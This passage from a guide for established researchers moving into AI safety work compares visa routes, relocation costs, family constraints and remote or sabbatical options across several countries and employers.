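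An Indian physicist who has worked at a British university for six years, for example, meets the nationality rule and has lived in Britain long enough for security clearance. They could start at UK AISI as soon as the vetting was complete if they had a Global Talent visa, but with a Skilled Worker visa they would first need UK AISI to sponsor them.

The mathematician could get the same Global Talent visa within a few months but would have no history of living in Britain. A post that needed only the baseline check might be possible, but one that needed security clearance might not be possible until about 2032. A lab or university in London is the more realistic first job for someone in that position.

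### Visiting before moving

Visitors to Britain can attend interviews and conferences, and a professor employed abroad can usually spend up to a year there on sabbatical, doing their own research. Visitors can't take a job with a British employer, so a work trial on live projects raises the same problem as in the United States. Germans need only an electronic travel authorisation to visit, while Indians need a visa.

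Visitors can't switch to a Global Talent visa from inside Britain. A professor who gets a job offer while visiting on sabbatical has to leave and apply from abroad.

Canada lets researchers work at a publicly funded university for up to 120 days without a work permit. Most of Europe limits visitors to 90 days in any 180, and a research stay may still need permission from the host country.

### Canada, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland

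The table compares Britain with four other countries that have AI safety employers. Times and fees are approximate, and embassies can take much longer.

| Country | Examples of employers | Main route | Usual time | Government fees, one person | Can a partner work? | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Global Talent visa | 5–8 weeks, plus preparation | £5,941 for five years | Yes | 3 years, under review |
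| Canada | LawZero, Mila | Employer-backed work permit | 1–3 months | C$240, plus C$1,000 from the employer | Usually, with a permit | Often possible after a year or more of work |
| Germany | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, universities | Researcher permit or EU Blue Card | 1–3 months | Under €200 | Yes | From 21 months on a Blue Card, with good German |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, universities | Employment Pass | 2–8 weeks | S$330 | Only with their own work pass | No fixed period, at the government's discretion |
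| Switzerland | ETH Zurich, Anthropic | Permit within a national quota | 2–4 months | Under CHF 300 | Usually | 5 or 10 years, depending on nationality |

Few researchers will have offers in several of these countries, so the job offer usually determines where they go. When there is a choice, citizenship matters most. The neuroscientist in Munich can work anywhere in the EU without a permit and would have to do little more than register to move to Switzerland. Moving to London would require a visa and cost nearly £6,000. The mathematician would need permission everywhere, and a Swiss employer would normally have to show that it could not find a suitable Swiss or EU candidate.

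Canada's main points system gives no points for age to applicants who are 45 or older, which counts against the most experienced researchers, although there are other routes. Quebec, where LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI, and Mila, a large AI institute, are both based, selects its own permanent residents and gives a lot of weight to French. Germany treats seniority more favourably, and can give leading scientists permanent residence as soon as they arrive.

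Singapore is the hardest of these countries for a couple with two careers, unless the researcher qualifies for the ONE Pass. This visa, for top earners and people with outstanding achievements, makes it easier for a spouse to work. But Singapore lets foreign workers who earn at least S$12,000 a month bring their parents on a long-term pass, which might matter more to the mathematician than everything else in the table. Permanent residence can make a family's sons liable for national service.

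### Researchers' accounts of paying and reapplying

In *Quantum researcher mobility* (2022), the quantum physicists Malik, Agudelo and Kunjwal, who come from Asia and Latin America, draw on their experience of working in Britain, Canada and continental Europe. They put the cost of a five-year move to Britain for a family of four at about £17,500, compared with roughly €600 for a two-year permit in Austria, which has a special category for researchers. Britain has become more expensive since then, as the health surcharge rose by 66 percent in February 2024, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *International talent is crucial*.

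They object in particular to costs that no one reimburses. At the time, an Indian researcher had to pay £190 for an academic visitor visa to attend a week-long conference in Britain, while a European needed no visa. Many funders pay for flights and hotels but refuse to pay for visas. Even if a grant covers the fee, the Indian researcher has less left for research than a European with the same grant. The Indian researcher must also apply again for each visit after the visa expires, or pay more for a longer visa.

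Malik and colleagues also describe how hard it is to renew a permit when each contract lasts only a year or two. Renewal can take months, during which a researcher often can't start the new job. They say some researchers have had to give up their flats and fly home to wait. Supervisors may prefer candidates who need no visa, because the money for a post can run out before a permit arrives.

This is a commentary, so it can't show how common these problems are. Its account of short contracts applies less to an established researcher who moves into a permanent job. But many AI safety jobs are fellowships or depend on a grant, and a professor who gives up tenure for one could face the same cycle of renewals in their fifties. Malik and colleagues praise the Global Talent visa for letting people change employer without reapplying, but criticise its cost.

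### Moving within the global South

Moving to a nearby country instead of Britain or North America doesn't necessarily avoid these barriers. The best evidence comes from South Africa, where more than 60 percent of postdocs were born abroad. *A National Study of Postdoctoral Research Fellows in South Africa* (Prozesky, van Schalkwyk and Mouton, 2024) found that about a third of the postdocs surveyed planned to leave the country when their position ended. Of the 146 who gave reasons, 36 percent said they would rather stay but couldn't because of immigration rules or visa problems. The only more common reason was better job opportunities elsewhere.

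The 36 percent figure probably understates the problem for foreigners, because the group also included South Africans, who need no visa. But it covers only people who had already decided to leave, and they were much earlier in their careers than established researchers.

The postdocs' comments resemble those of the quantum physicists. Several had waited months for a visa, and one went unpaid from January 2020 to September 2021 while waiting. Others had to renew their visas every year, sometimes applying before the university had confirmed their next contract. Some said their spouses weren't allowed to work. Officials had twice refused to let one postdoc's wife and three-year-old son even visit, because they thought the postdoc had too little money to support them.

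Half of those who planned to leave and named a destination chose the United States or Canada. AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation in Cape Town, is a possible employer for the philosopher in Lagos, but a Nigerian would need a South African permit to work there. Nigerians were among the postdocs who reported long delays.

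## What relocation costs a household

A higher salary abroad can leave a family worse off, especially if one partner has to stop working. In the example below, a $180,000 job in Berkeley would leave the mathematician's family about $3,000 a year worse off than staying in Bengaluru if the spouse could not work, and $34,000 better off if the spouse could. The neuroscientist, with no partner or children to move, would gain from the same offer.

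### Calculating the yearly gain

A household can compare two places by working out what it would have left each year in each of them:

**Balance = P + Q + R − H − C − E − S**

- **P** is the researcher's pay after income and payroll taxes, but before their own pension contributions, which they keep.
- **Q** is the partner's pay on the same basis.
- **R** is what the researcher's employer pays into a pension.
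- **H** is housing, including utilities and local property charges.
- **C** is childcare and schooling.
- **E** is everyday spending, such as food, transport and health care.
- **S** is support for relatives, including the cost of visiting them.

A household's yearly gain from moving is its yearly balance in the new place minus its balance at home. Losing a partner's income or pension rights lowers the balance in the new place. One-off costs, such as visas, reduce the yearly gain by their total divided by the number of years the household expects to stay.

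It is worth working out the balance without R as well, because nobody can pay rent with a pension contribution.

### Two offers for the mathematician

The rents come from published data, and the taxes are estimates based on 2026 rates. Most of the other amounts are assumptions, which a real family should replace with its own figures. The exchange rates are 90 rupees to the dollar, $1.35 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

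In Bengaluru the mathematician earns $38,000 before tax and the spouse takes home $20,000. The family pays $1,000 a year for a campus flat that comes with the professorship. The children are 10 and 15, and their private schools cost $5,000 a year in total.

The Berkeley nonprofit offers $180,000, close to the most common salary in the tax filings that Kidd collected, and pays 4 percent of salary into a pension. The London offer, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is £90,000. That is the middle of the second of AISI's five pay levels, the level at which it expected to hire for the *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post it advertised this summer.

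Housing authorities use rent benchmarks to set subsidies and public housing rents. For three bedrooms in 2026, the benchmark is $3,724 a month in Oakland (Oakland Housing Authority's *Voucher Payment Standards* (2025)), $4,118 in one Berkeley postcode (Berkeley Housing Authority's *Payment Standards* (2025)) and $4,604 in San Francisco (San Francisco Housing Authority's *2026 Fair Market Rents and Flat Rents* (2025)). The budget uses the Berkeley figure. Newcomers will often pay more than these benchmarks. Rentometer's *Average Rent in San Francisco County* (2026) put three bedrooms in San Francisco at $6,126 in November.

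For London, the budget uses the average private rent of £2,317 a month from ONS's *Private rent and house prices, UK* (2026), plus £350 for utilities and council tax. The average covers homes of all sizes and includes rents paid by existing tenants, so a family of four moving there would probably pay more.

If the spouse works, the assumed salary is $75,000 in Berkeley or £40,000 in London. The Berkeley figure is based on a survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which found that H-1B workers' spouses with work permits earned an average of $73,000 to $76,000 in some of their most common fields around 2019. Wages have risen since, but many of those spouses worked in technology or medicine, so a teacher might earn less.

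| Thousands of dollars a year | Stay in Bengaluru | Berkeley, spouse can't work | Berkeley, spouse works | London, spouse has no job | London, spouse works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's take-home pay (P) | 31 | 136 | 136 | 85 | 85 |
| Partner's take-home pay (Q) | 20 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 44 |
| Housing (H) | −1 | −49 | −49 | −43 | −43 |
| Childcare and schooling (C) | −5 | −2 | −10 | −1 | −7 |
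| Everyday spending (E) | −15 | −50 | −50 | −38 | −38 |
| Support for relatives (S) | −2 | −12 | −12 | −9 | −9 |
| **Cash left over** | **28** | **23** | **60** | **−6** | **32** |
| Employer's pension contribution (R) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| **Balance** | **33** | **30** | **67** | **11** | **49** |
| **Gain from moving** | | **−3** | **+34** | **−22** | **+16** |

The children attend state schools in both cities. Childcare costs more in the columns where both parents work because only then does the 10-year-old need after-school and holiday care. Support for relatives rises because the family would pay a carer in Bengaluru to provide the care it now gives the mathematician's parent, and would fly home once a year.

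London could easily be the better offer, even though its salary is about a third lower than Berkeley's. A Global Talent visa would let the spouse work in London immediately, while in Berkeley the spouse would have to wait at least until a green-card petition succeeded. If that took years, the fair comparison would be between a gain of $16,000 in London and a loss of $3,000 in Berkeley.

Three-quarters of the London gain is pension, so the family could spend only the remaining quarter now. If the family had to pay for its own visas, they would cost £21,174, or about $5,700 a year over five years. A deposit and the first month's rent would add about £5,000 upfront.

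### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Berkeley budget in which the spouse can't work.

| Change | Yearly gain from moving |
|---|---|
| None | −$3,000 |
| Spouse has no income in Bengaluru | +$17,000 |
| Spouse takes home $40,000 in Bengaluru | −$23,000 |
| Family rents in San Francisco at Rentometer's average | −$27,000 |
| Salary is $120,000, the bottom of FAR.AI's range for research scientists | −$43,000 |
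| Salary is $285,548, the bottom of METR's range | +$69,000 |

If the spouse could not work, the family would need a salary of about $185,000 to break even. FAR.AI's research scientist range barely reaches that, while METR's starts $100,000 above it. Whether the family breaks even therefore depends on the spouse's right to work at many nonprofits, but not at the best-paying ones.

That right may also disappear. *US revives plan to end work permits for some H-4 spouses* (Raj, 2026) reports that DHS has again listed a proposal to stop issuing these permits to spouses on H-4 visas, which are for the families of H-1B workers. The proposal is at an early stage, current permits remain valid, and a similar plan in Trump's first term was never carried out. Indian families would be affected most. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, cites a Congressional Research Service report that 93 percent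 of about 126,000 permits approved by 2017 went to Indian citizens, and 94 percent to women.

A family that can barely afford Berkeley on one salary is safer budgeting as though the spouse will never get a work permit.

### The neuroscientist's simpler budget

Suppose the neuroscientist lives alone in Munich, earns €85,000 before tax and takes home €51,000. Housing costs €17,000 and everyday spending €15,000, which leaves €19,000 in cash. The employer's pension contributions bring the balance to €32,000.

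The same £90,000 job in London would leave a balance of about €40,000, assuming a one-bedroom flat costs £1,800 a month before bills. After visa costs, the gain is about €7,000 a year. The Berkeley job would leave about €58,000, a gain of €26,000, assuming a one-bedroom flat costs $2,641 a month, the housing authority's figure.

Losing a pension could easily cancel the neuroscientist's financial gain from moving to London. Some permanent researchers in Germany are civil servants, and those who resign usually lose their civil service pension and get credit in the ordinary state scheme instead, which is worth much less. A loss of €10,000 a year would be enough to cancel the gain.

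Indian professors who joined a central government institution before 2004 have a similar problem, because resigning can forfeit a pension that they would keep by retiring early. Anyone with such a pension should get a written estimate before giving notice.

### Couples who move for one partner's job

Economists call someone who moves for a partner's job a "tied mover". The best recent evidence on tied movers is *Moving to Opportunity, Together* (Jayachandran, Nassal and colleagues, 2026), which uses official records to follow 19,953 German and 47,313 Swedish couples before and after a move to a different local labour market. Over roughly the first five years, men's earnings rose by about 10 percent in Germany and 6 percent in Sweden, while women's barely changed. Women's earnings grew later, but by less than men's.

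Having children around the time of the move did not explain the gap, and single men and women gained about equally from moving. Jayachandran and colleagues also looked at mass layoffs to see whose job prompts a move. A couple's chance of moving rose by about half in Germany and doubled in Sweden when the man lost his job, but did not change when the woman lost hers.

Men gain more than women when couples move, and men's higher earnings explain only part of the difference. In German couples where the woman had the higher earning potential, the man still gained more from moving. German couples behaved as though a euro earned by the woman was worth about 50 cents earned by the man, and Swedish couples as though it was worth 80 cents.

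French women did worse. *Following Along* (Feuillade, 2024) found that women with partners lost about 7 percent of their earnings in the two years after a move, and that the household's total income typically fell. Many couples seem to move even when it doesn't pay, which is a good reason to do the sum above before accepting an offer.

These results need some adjustment for established researchers moving abroad. In the German and Swedish study, at least one partner was aged 25 to 45, and the gap between men and women was smallest among couples whose average age was 40 to 50. But these couples moved within Germany or within Sweden, where both partners could legally work and employers recognised their qualifications. The mathematician's spouse might have neither advantage, so the loss could be much larger.

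Researchers often have partners with demanding careers. The Clayman Institute's *Dual-Career Academic Couples* found that more than 70 percent of faculty at 13 leading US universities had a working partner, and more than a third had an academic partner. Half of the men in academic couples said their own job came first, compared with 20 percent of the women, according to The Society Pages, a sociology site.

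*Leaving Academia*, by Fisher, Tao and colleagues, examines partners who give up academic careers. It draws on a 2022 and 2023 survey of staff at 100 US colleges and universities, in which 4,425 respondents had a partner who was, or had meant to become, an academic. About 22 percent of those partners had left the academic path. A third of those who left did so at least partly to put the respondent's career or the family first.

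People who left academia for personal reasons were less likely to have a job than those who left for purely professional ones, and earned less if they had one. Men and women were about equally likely to leave overall, but this pay penalty was larger for women.

The survey doesn't isolate the effect of relocating, because some partners gave up academic careers without moving. People who leave for family reasons may also want shorter hours or less demanding work, which would lower their pay even without a move.

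### Children's schooling and custody

*The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) traced the careers of 10,051 leading life scientists in the United States and found that they were less likely to move when they had adolescent children. The effect was strongest for mothers.

*Why do scientists move and why should we care?*, Ganguli's summary of the research, reports that scientists were more likely to move over 50 miles just before their oldest child started high school, less likely while they had children aged 14 to 17, and more likely again once the youngest had finished. These moves were between American institutions. A move from Bengaluru to London would also change a child's curriculum and exams, so having teenagers is probably an even bigger obstacle.

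The mathematician's children are five years apart, which leaves only a short window for moving. When the older one finishes school at 18, the younger one will be 13 and about to enter the years when moving is difficult. The family could also move when the older child is 16, between India's class 10 exams and the start of A-levels in England. An employer willing to wait six months for the right person could make that possible.

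English universities usually charge international fees, often £25,000 a year or more, to students without settled status. Three years of those fees would wipe out several years of the financial gain from moving to London. A family with a 15-year-old should check the rules before accepting an offer, because getting settlement a year late could mean paying international fees.

Separated parents may be unable to take their children, because they usually need the other parent's consent or a court's permission to move a child abroad. Moving a child without it can count as child abduction. A court may refuse permission however good the job is. A parent who shares custody should therefore talk to a family lawyer before an immigration lawyer.

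### Ageing parents and existing homes

A paid carer can cook, clean and take the mathematician's parent to the doctor. The budget allows about $6,000 a year for this in Bengaluru, but the cost will rise as the parent's needs grow. The mathematician would still have to hire the carer, notice when things go wrong and make medical decisions from Berkeley, with a time difference of about half a day.

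Brothers or sisters nearby could make this manageable. For an only child, the realistic choice may be between staying and moving later.

*An intersectional gender analysis of familial and socio-cultural drivers* reports interviews with researchers in sub-Saharan Africa. Those who had young children and were married to another scientist called mobility their greatest obstacle. Some couples took turns travelling, and women described looking after the children alone while their husbands were away. Taking turns might be practical for conferences or a six-week residency, but it works poorly for a permanent job on another continent.

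If the mathematician resigned, the family would also lose the campus flat. If the family later returned to Bengaluru, it might pay $9,000 a year for something similar. Before resigning, the mathematician should ask for unpaid leave and find out whether the family could keep the flat during it.

Homeowners can let their home or sell it. Letting gives them a home to return to, but they become landlords from abroad and may have to file tax returns in two countries. Selling releases money for the move but is costly to reverse. In Munich, taxes and fees add roughly 9 percent to the price of a flat, so someone who sold a flat for €600,000 and later bought another at the same price would pay about €54,000 in buying costs alone. For a trial of a year or two, letting is usually better.

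### What employers pay towards a move

Employers say little in public about relocation help. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* promises "relocation support" and some flexibility about office attendance while people move. It also lists health insurance for dependants, a $500 monthly stipend for wellbeing and saving time, and green-card sponsorship for eligible jobs. METR lists relocation support too, but neither employer says how much it provides. UK AISI's summer posting doesn't mention relocation help, though it may be negotiable.

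A typical relocation package covers flights, shipping and a few weeks of temporary housing. It may not cover a rental deposit or the cost of breaking a lease at home, and it almost never replaces a partner's lost salary. Candidates should ask whether they would have to repay the money if they left the job within a year or two.

Researchers should also ask whether the employer will cover the tax on a relocation payment. The United States treats the payment as income, so without that help $20,000 might be worth only $12,000. Britain exempts up to £8,000 of qualifying costs.

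None of these three employers lists help with finding work for a partner. Universities often offer it because they lose candidates otherwise, although Fisher and colleagues note that many still make no effort. In London or the Bay Area, where dozens of AI safety organisations hire from the same small pool, introductions for a partner would take an employer little effort. For a couple in the mathematician's position, a second job could pay more each year than the whole relocation package.

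### Whether lab pay covers the costs

A frontier-lab salary would solve most of the financial problem. At $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment work in San Francisco, the mathematician would take home about $244,000. Even if the spouse could not work, the family would have roughly $100,000 more each year than in Bengaluru, not counting any shares. Renting in San Francisco at Rentometer's average would reduce that gain to about $79,000, which would easily pay for better care for the parent, several trips home a year and a tutor for the 15-year-old.

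This is a good answer for people with offers from labs or from METR, which also pays enough, but it doesn't help someone choosing between FAR.AI and UK AISI. The Berkeley offer of $180,000 is only slightly above the median income for a family of four in the Oakland area, which is $162,800 according to the City of Pleasanton's *2026 Income Guidelines* (2026).

High lab pay may also make moving harder for everyone else. *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026) reports that average asking rents in the San Francisco area rose by more than $1,000 in a year, to $4,600 a month, as AI companies expanded. Some renters have offered landlords up to a year's rent upfront, and one home listing raised the possibility of payment in OpenAI or Anthropic shares. A newly arrived nonprofit researcher with no American credit history has to compete for a flat with people who can make such offers.

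A higher salary also doesn't give a spouse permission to work. DHS's *Employment Authorization for Certain H-4 Dependent Spouses* (2014) acknowledged that the old ban often caused "personal and economic hardship", which grew the longer a family stayed. The American Bazaar reports that a survey of more than 100 South Asian H-4 holders linked being able to work with better mental health. The survey was small and came from a group opposed to ending the permits, but the finding is easy to believe. A lab salary can replace the $20,000 that the mathematician's spouse earned in Bengaluru, but the spouse may never make up for five years out of their profession.

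The spouse would also depend on the mathematician for the right to stay in the country. If the mathematician lost the job or the couple divorced, the spouse could lose that right within months. Savings would make this easier to manage, so a family with a lab salary might reasonably set aside a year's living costs before spending anything on a bigger home.

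## Working remotely or from a local institution

An established researcher can work on AI safety without relocating, by taking a remote job with a nonprofit or by starting the research in their current post. Nonprofits advertise most remote jobs at between $80,000 and $275,000 a year, well below what the labs pay in San Francisco but at least double the mathematician's salary in Bengaluru. Staying at a university is safer, though teaching takes up much of the week and researchers may not have access to the newest models.

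| Arrangement | Legal form | Tax and benefits | Typical pay | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of record | Employee of a local company | Payroll tax and legal minimum benefits at home | $80,000–$275,000 | The foreign organisation runs out of money |
| Contracting | Self-employed | Researcher pays own tax, insurance and pension | $50–$100 an hour | Authorities decide it was really employment |
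| Visiting or part-time post | Short contract, or guest on the home payroll | May involve two tax systems | A share of a full salary | The visit ends and the project stops |
| Sabbatical at a hub | Employee on leave | Pension and insurance usually continue | Half to full salary, sometimes a stipend | The university refuses leave or requires a return |
| Existing university job | Unchanged | Unchanged | Normal salary | Teaching crowds out the research |
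| Regional organisation | Local employee | Local | Varies widely | Few senior posts, short-term funding |

### Employment through a local company

Many safety nonprofits have a legal entity in only one or two countries, so they can't run a payroll in Bengaluru or Munich. They can instead hire through an employer of record, a local company that legally employs the researcher on the nonprofit's behalf. The nonprofit directs the work and pays the company for the salary, the employer's social contributions and a fee that is often several hundred dollars a month. The researcher gets a local payslip and the leave and pension that local law requires. They don't need a visa because they already have the right to work there.

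According to *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI employs its staff outside the United States this way and asks them to overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. The neuroscientist in Munich would have to work in the early evening, and the mathematician in Bengaluru around midnight. According to a later version, FAR.AI also employs people directly in Singapore and uses either an employer of record or a contract elsewhere.

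The later version is more inviting to senior people. FAR.AI offers to "incubate" an experienced scientist's agenda with its own staff and infrastructure, and asks senior researchers with a strong vision to pitch new directions. Applicants must still complete a 72-minute programming assessment and then a paid trial of up to a week, which a professor could do during a vacation.

Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask whether the employer's contributions come on top of the advertised salary. If a $120,000 budget must also cover contributions worth 20 percent of pay, the salary is $100,000.

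Local employment law may give the researcher notice and severance pay, but the job still depends on a foreign organisation's funding. German rules on hired-out labour can also limit such an arrangement to 18 months with one client, so the neuroscientist should find out how the company deals with that before resigning a permanent post.

### Working as a contractor

Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, let candidates choose between employment and a contract when it hired this spring (Timaeus, 2026). Contractors got 30 percent more pay in place of benefits.

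Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*, from January, advertised $50 to $100 an hour, derived from salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. Adding 30 percent to $80,000 gives $104,000, or $50 an hour over a full working year of 2,080 hours.

The $24,000 premium is worth less once unpaid time off is counted. Timaeus gives employees five weeks of paid vacation. A contractor on $50 an hour who took the same five weeks off would lose $10,000, leaving $14,000 to cover public holidays, sick leave, insurance and a pension.

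A contractor who works entirely outside the United States generally owes income tax at home but not to the US government, and has to file and pay it themselves. A full-time contractor in India would normally also have to register for goods and services tax, even though exported services are usually free of it.

Contracting most often causes problems when someone works full-time for one organisation that sets their hours and tasks, because the authorities may then treat the contractor as an employee and demand years of unpaid social contributions. Germany is strict about this, so an employer of record may be safer for the neuroscientist.

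A contract is most useful to a professor as a side job. Many universities allow about one day a week of outside work, with permission. Working one eight-hour day a week at $50 an hour for 46 weeks would earn $18,400 a year before tax, nearly half of the mathematician's salary. Timaeus doesn't advertise one-day contracts, but a mathematician with a background in algebraic geometry, as some of its staff have, could reasonably ask for one.

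### Employers that hire remotely in 2026

Several other nonprofits take remote researchers but usually prefer people nearby. Truthful AI, a Berkeley group that experiments on language models, accepts applicants from abroad but would rather have them in the office, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist, Truthful AI*. PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS) brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. It advertised remote jobs this spring but preferred long-term staff to live in the Bay Area or London. Its listing on the job board Escape the City for interpretability jobs, which study the inner workings of AI models, also includes a strong preference for people available during the US East Coast working day, which starts at 7:30 p.m. in Bengaluru in winter.

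Resolution's *Research Scientist* job is open to remote applicants. The organization plans a large office in Berkeley, with other researchers working from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It may also be more financially secure than most remote employers, with initial funding of $160 million according to *Resolution*, an entry in Built In Charlotte's company directory.

Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role is based in San Francisco, but the company allows "exceptional candidates" to work remotely, case by case. The posting doesn't specify whether this extends to people outside the United States. Anthropic wants a strong scientific record in any field, which is encouraging for the neuroscientist, but it also wants some previous work on interpretability, and everyone on the team writes code.

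Remote jobs often have a geographical limit. AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer* (2026) advertises a "fully remote" job that is open only within the United States. When MIRI was hiring for communications work, it accepted remote staff who could visit California one to four times a year, but warned foreigners that it probably couldn't get them permission to move there. That warning matters little to someone who wants to stay in their own country, though the visits might still require a visa.

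| Employer | Where staff can work | Advertised yearly pay | Does pay depend on location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI (*Research Scientist*) | Most countries | $120,000–$190,000 | Yes |
| Timaeus | Remote, with offices in Berkeley, London and Melbourne | $80,000–$200,000 | Yes |
| Truthful AI (Effective Altruism Opportunities Board) | United States or abroad | $150,000–$275,000 | Yes |
| PrincInt (Escape the City) | Remote | £100,000–£250,000 | Yes |
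| AE Studio | United States only | $180,000–$240,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, interpretability | San Francisco, remote by exception | $315,000–$560,000 | Not stated |

None of the four employers that adjust pay by location publishes a full formula. Timaeus comes closest, with a 25 percent bonus for working at one of its three hubs. The top of its spring range, $200,000, is the January maximum of $160,000 plus that bonus, so a remote employee in Bengaluru would probably earn at most $160,000. FAR.AI and Truthful AI might offer someone in India less than the bottom of their ranges. Candidates should ask for the figure for their city before starting a work test.

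### Short visits and part-time posts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit that works on theoretical problems, takes visiting researchers year-round, typically for ten weeks. Most of its staff started as visitors, and it holds people who apply directly for permanent jobs to a much higher standard. ARC mainly wants people with a strong theoretical background in subjects such as mathematics or physics.

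An Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listing for ARC offers full-time, part-time and visiting arrangements, salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, and sponsorship for a cap-exempt H-1B. If ARC paid visitors at the same rate, the mathematician would earn about $29,000 to $77,000 for a ten-week summer visit, which is between most of a year's salary and two years' salary.

The hiring process may also suit a mathematician. ARC (2023) used a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a day of interviews in Berkeley. ARC preferred people to work in its office, but was then willing to discuss remote or part-time work in some circumstances. Working part-time from home, after a visit, would be close to ideal for someone with a family in Bengaluru.

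A paid visit can make the researcher taxable in both countries. Tax treaties usually prevent double taxation, and some exempt short academic visits, but the researcher may have to claim the relief. Pension contributions may stop if the researcher takes unpaid leave, so it is often better to stay on their university's payroll and have the host reimburse the university.

### Spending a sabbatical at a hub

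Universities that grant sabbaticals commonly pay full salary for one semester or half salary for a year. An outside fellowship can cover the rest of a full year's salary, and other fields have established ways to do this. The UConn Humanities Institute gives visiting scholars $50,000, often by paying their home institution, so that they keep their normal salary and don't have to teach. A safety nonprofit could do the same for a visiting professor.

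Under the University of Virginia's *Faculty Policies*, a fellowship for a semester of leave in the College of Arts and Sciences must cover half the professor's yearly salary and benefits, and a fellowship for a full year must cover all of both. If the fellowship pays less, the college can make up the difference. For example, if a professor earns $150,000 and benefits add 30 percent, a semester costs $97,500. If the fellowship pays $60,000, the college can add the remaining $37,500.

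The college does this only for competitive, well-known awards. A dean who has never heard of an AI safety fellowship might not be persuaded, so the host should tell the dean how many people applied and who the previous fellows were.

Some universities pay for retraining. The University of Illinois' *LAS Study in a Second Discipline Program* supports tenured staff who want expertise in a subject far from their own. A philosopher there could use it to study machine learning before approaching any employer.

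Leave often takes a year to arrange, and a university may require the professor to return afterwards or repay the salary. A bigger risk is that the work stops when the visitor goes home. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) tried to avoid this by bringing people together for six weeks of full-time work on the mathematics of alignment. Its stated aim was for them to then raise philanthropic money for new research groups or other projects. That is a better model for a professor than a visit that produces a single paper.

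### Starting from an existing university job

A professor who wins an alignment grant does not need a new contract. The grant normally goes to the university, which takes a share for overheads and spends the rest on a postdoc, computing or someone to cover the professor's teaching.

Timaeus also announced a Research Fellows Program this spring for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to contribute while keeping their academic posts. It would suit the mathematician better than any other scheme here. But Timaeus's founders set up Resolution soon afterwards and brought researchers with them, so the programme may no longer exist.

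Senior researchers can occasionally enter the field through a local programme. In late 2025 the University of Sydney hosted *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a two-month Sydney Mathematical Research Institute programme for mathematicians. Daniel Murfet organised it with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. An Australian professor could join without leaving the country or changing jobs.

AI tools may make this part-time route more practical. Timaeus reports that AI assistants already do much of the work of calculating, coding and running experiments, and that the hard part is now checking what they produce. It compares the job to supervising graduate students and looks for candidates who have done that. If Timaeus is right, someone with twenty years of experience supervising students but weak programming skills is a better prospect than they were two years ago. They still need time to check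 the work, which a professor with a full teaching load may not have.

### A survey of Australia and New Zealand

The best evidence on how much local jobs matter comes from Australia and New Zealand. An organiser there interviewed 35 people in AI safety for about an hour each and grouped their obstacles into 15 barriers. The organiser then surveyed 37 people, of whom 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

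A lack of local, well-paid jobs had the highest average, at 3.11, just above "moderately". A lack of mentorship averaged 3.03, and financial limits, such as being unable to take unpaid time off to retrain, averaged 2.24.

| Average rating, 0 to 5 | All | Technical (21 people) | Governance and policy (13 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
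| Lack of strong local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |

With so few respondents, the gap of 0.08 between jobs and mentorship means very little. But people in technical work rated the lack of mentorship as the worse problem, while people in governance rated the lack of jobs as worse, perhaps because many policy jobs are in government and tied to one country. A remote research job would solve the lack of local jobs but might not provide a mentor.

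The survey didn't report results by seniority. An established researcher needs less help choosing problems and writing papers than a recent graduate does, but may need just as much help with machine learning.

### Regional organisations

Australia has since created some of the missing jobs. Its government advertised the first posts at an AI Safety Institute in the winter of 2025–26. The advertised salaries were A$180,000–200,000 for the head of research and testing and A$122,000–173,000 for research scientists. Staff can work from anywhere in the country, but they must be Australian citizens. By May, ABC News (2026) was reporting that the institute was about to open.

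The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened its senior research job, *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing*, to some people from other sciences. It asked for about five years of rigorous empirical research and accepted fields such as psychometrics and cognitive science. However, the ideal candidate would also have led research on frontier AI systems, which would rule out most psychologists.

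The institute may still struggle to attract people. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, polled 139 professionals in AI safety and policy. Ninety percent called an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half said a budget below $10 million a year would put them off. These are only poll answers, and some respondents would presumably take the job anyway.

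Outside Australia and Singapore, local organisations mostly offer training and community. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, probably the largest in Latin America, has a couple of hundred members. It runs courses and a six-month scholarship, and its members publish research on topics such as supervising AI systems through debate. But no Latin American university seems to have a technical alignment laboratory, and two of the region's best-known training programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, have closed. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the region's safety organisations, has given them roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants, which would pay fewer than three METR researchers for a year at the bottom of METR's pay range.

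A Latin American professor can do useful work from an existing post. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, which tests in English and Portuguese whether how often a model refuses harmful requests depends on which minority group the requests target. Safety training often works less well outside English, so researchers who know the language being tested have an advantage over a laboratory in Berkeley.

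AI Safety Nigeria runs courses for researchers and officials. One of its organisers estimates that ten or fewer people work on AI safety in Africa, most of them alongside another job and without dedicated funding. The true number is probably higher, since the University of Cape Town has an AI safety research hub and AI Safety South Africa works in the same city. Still, a philosopher in Lagos is more likely to find a salary through a remote employer than through a Nigerian one.

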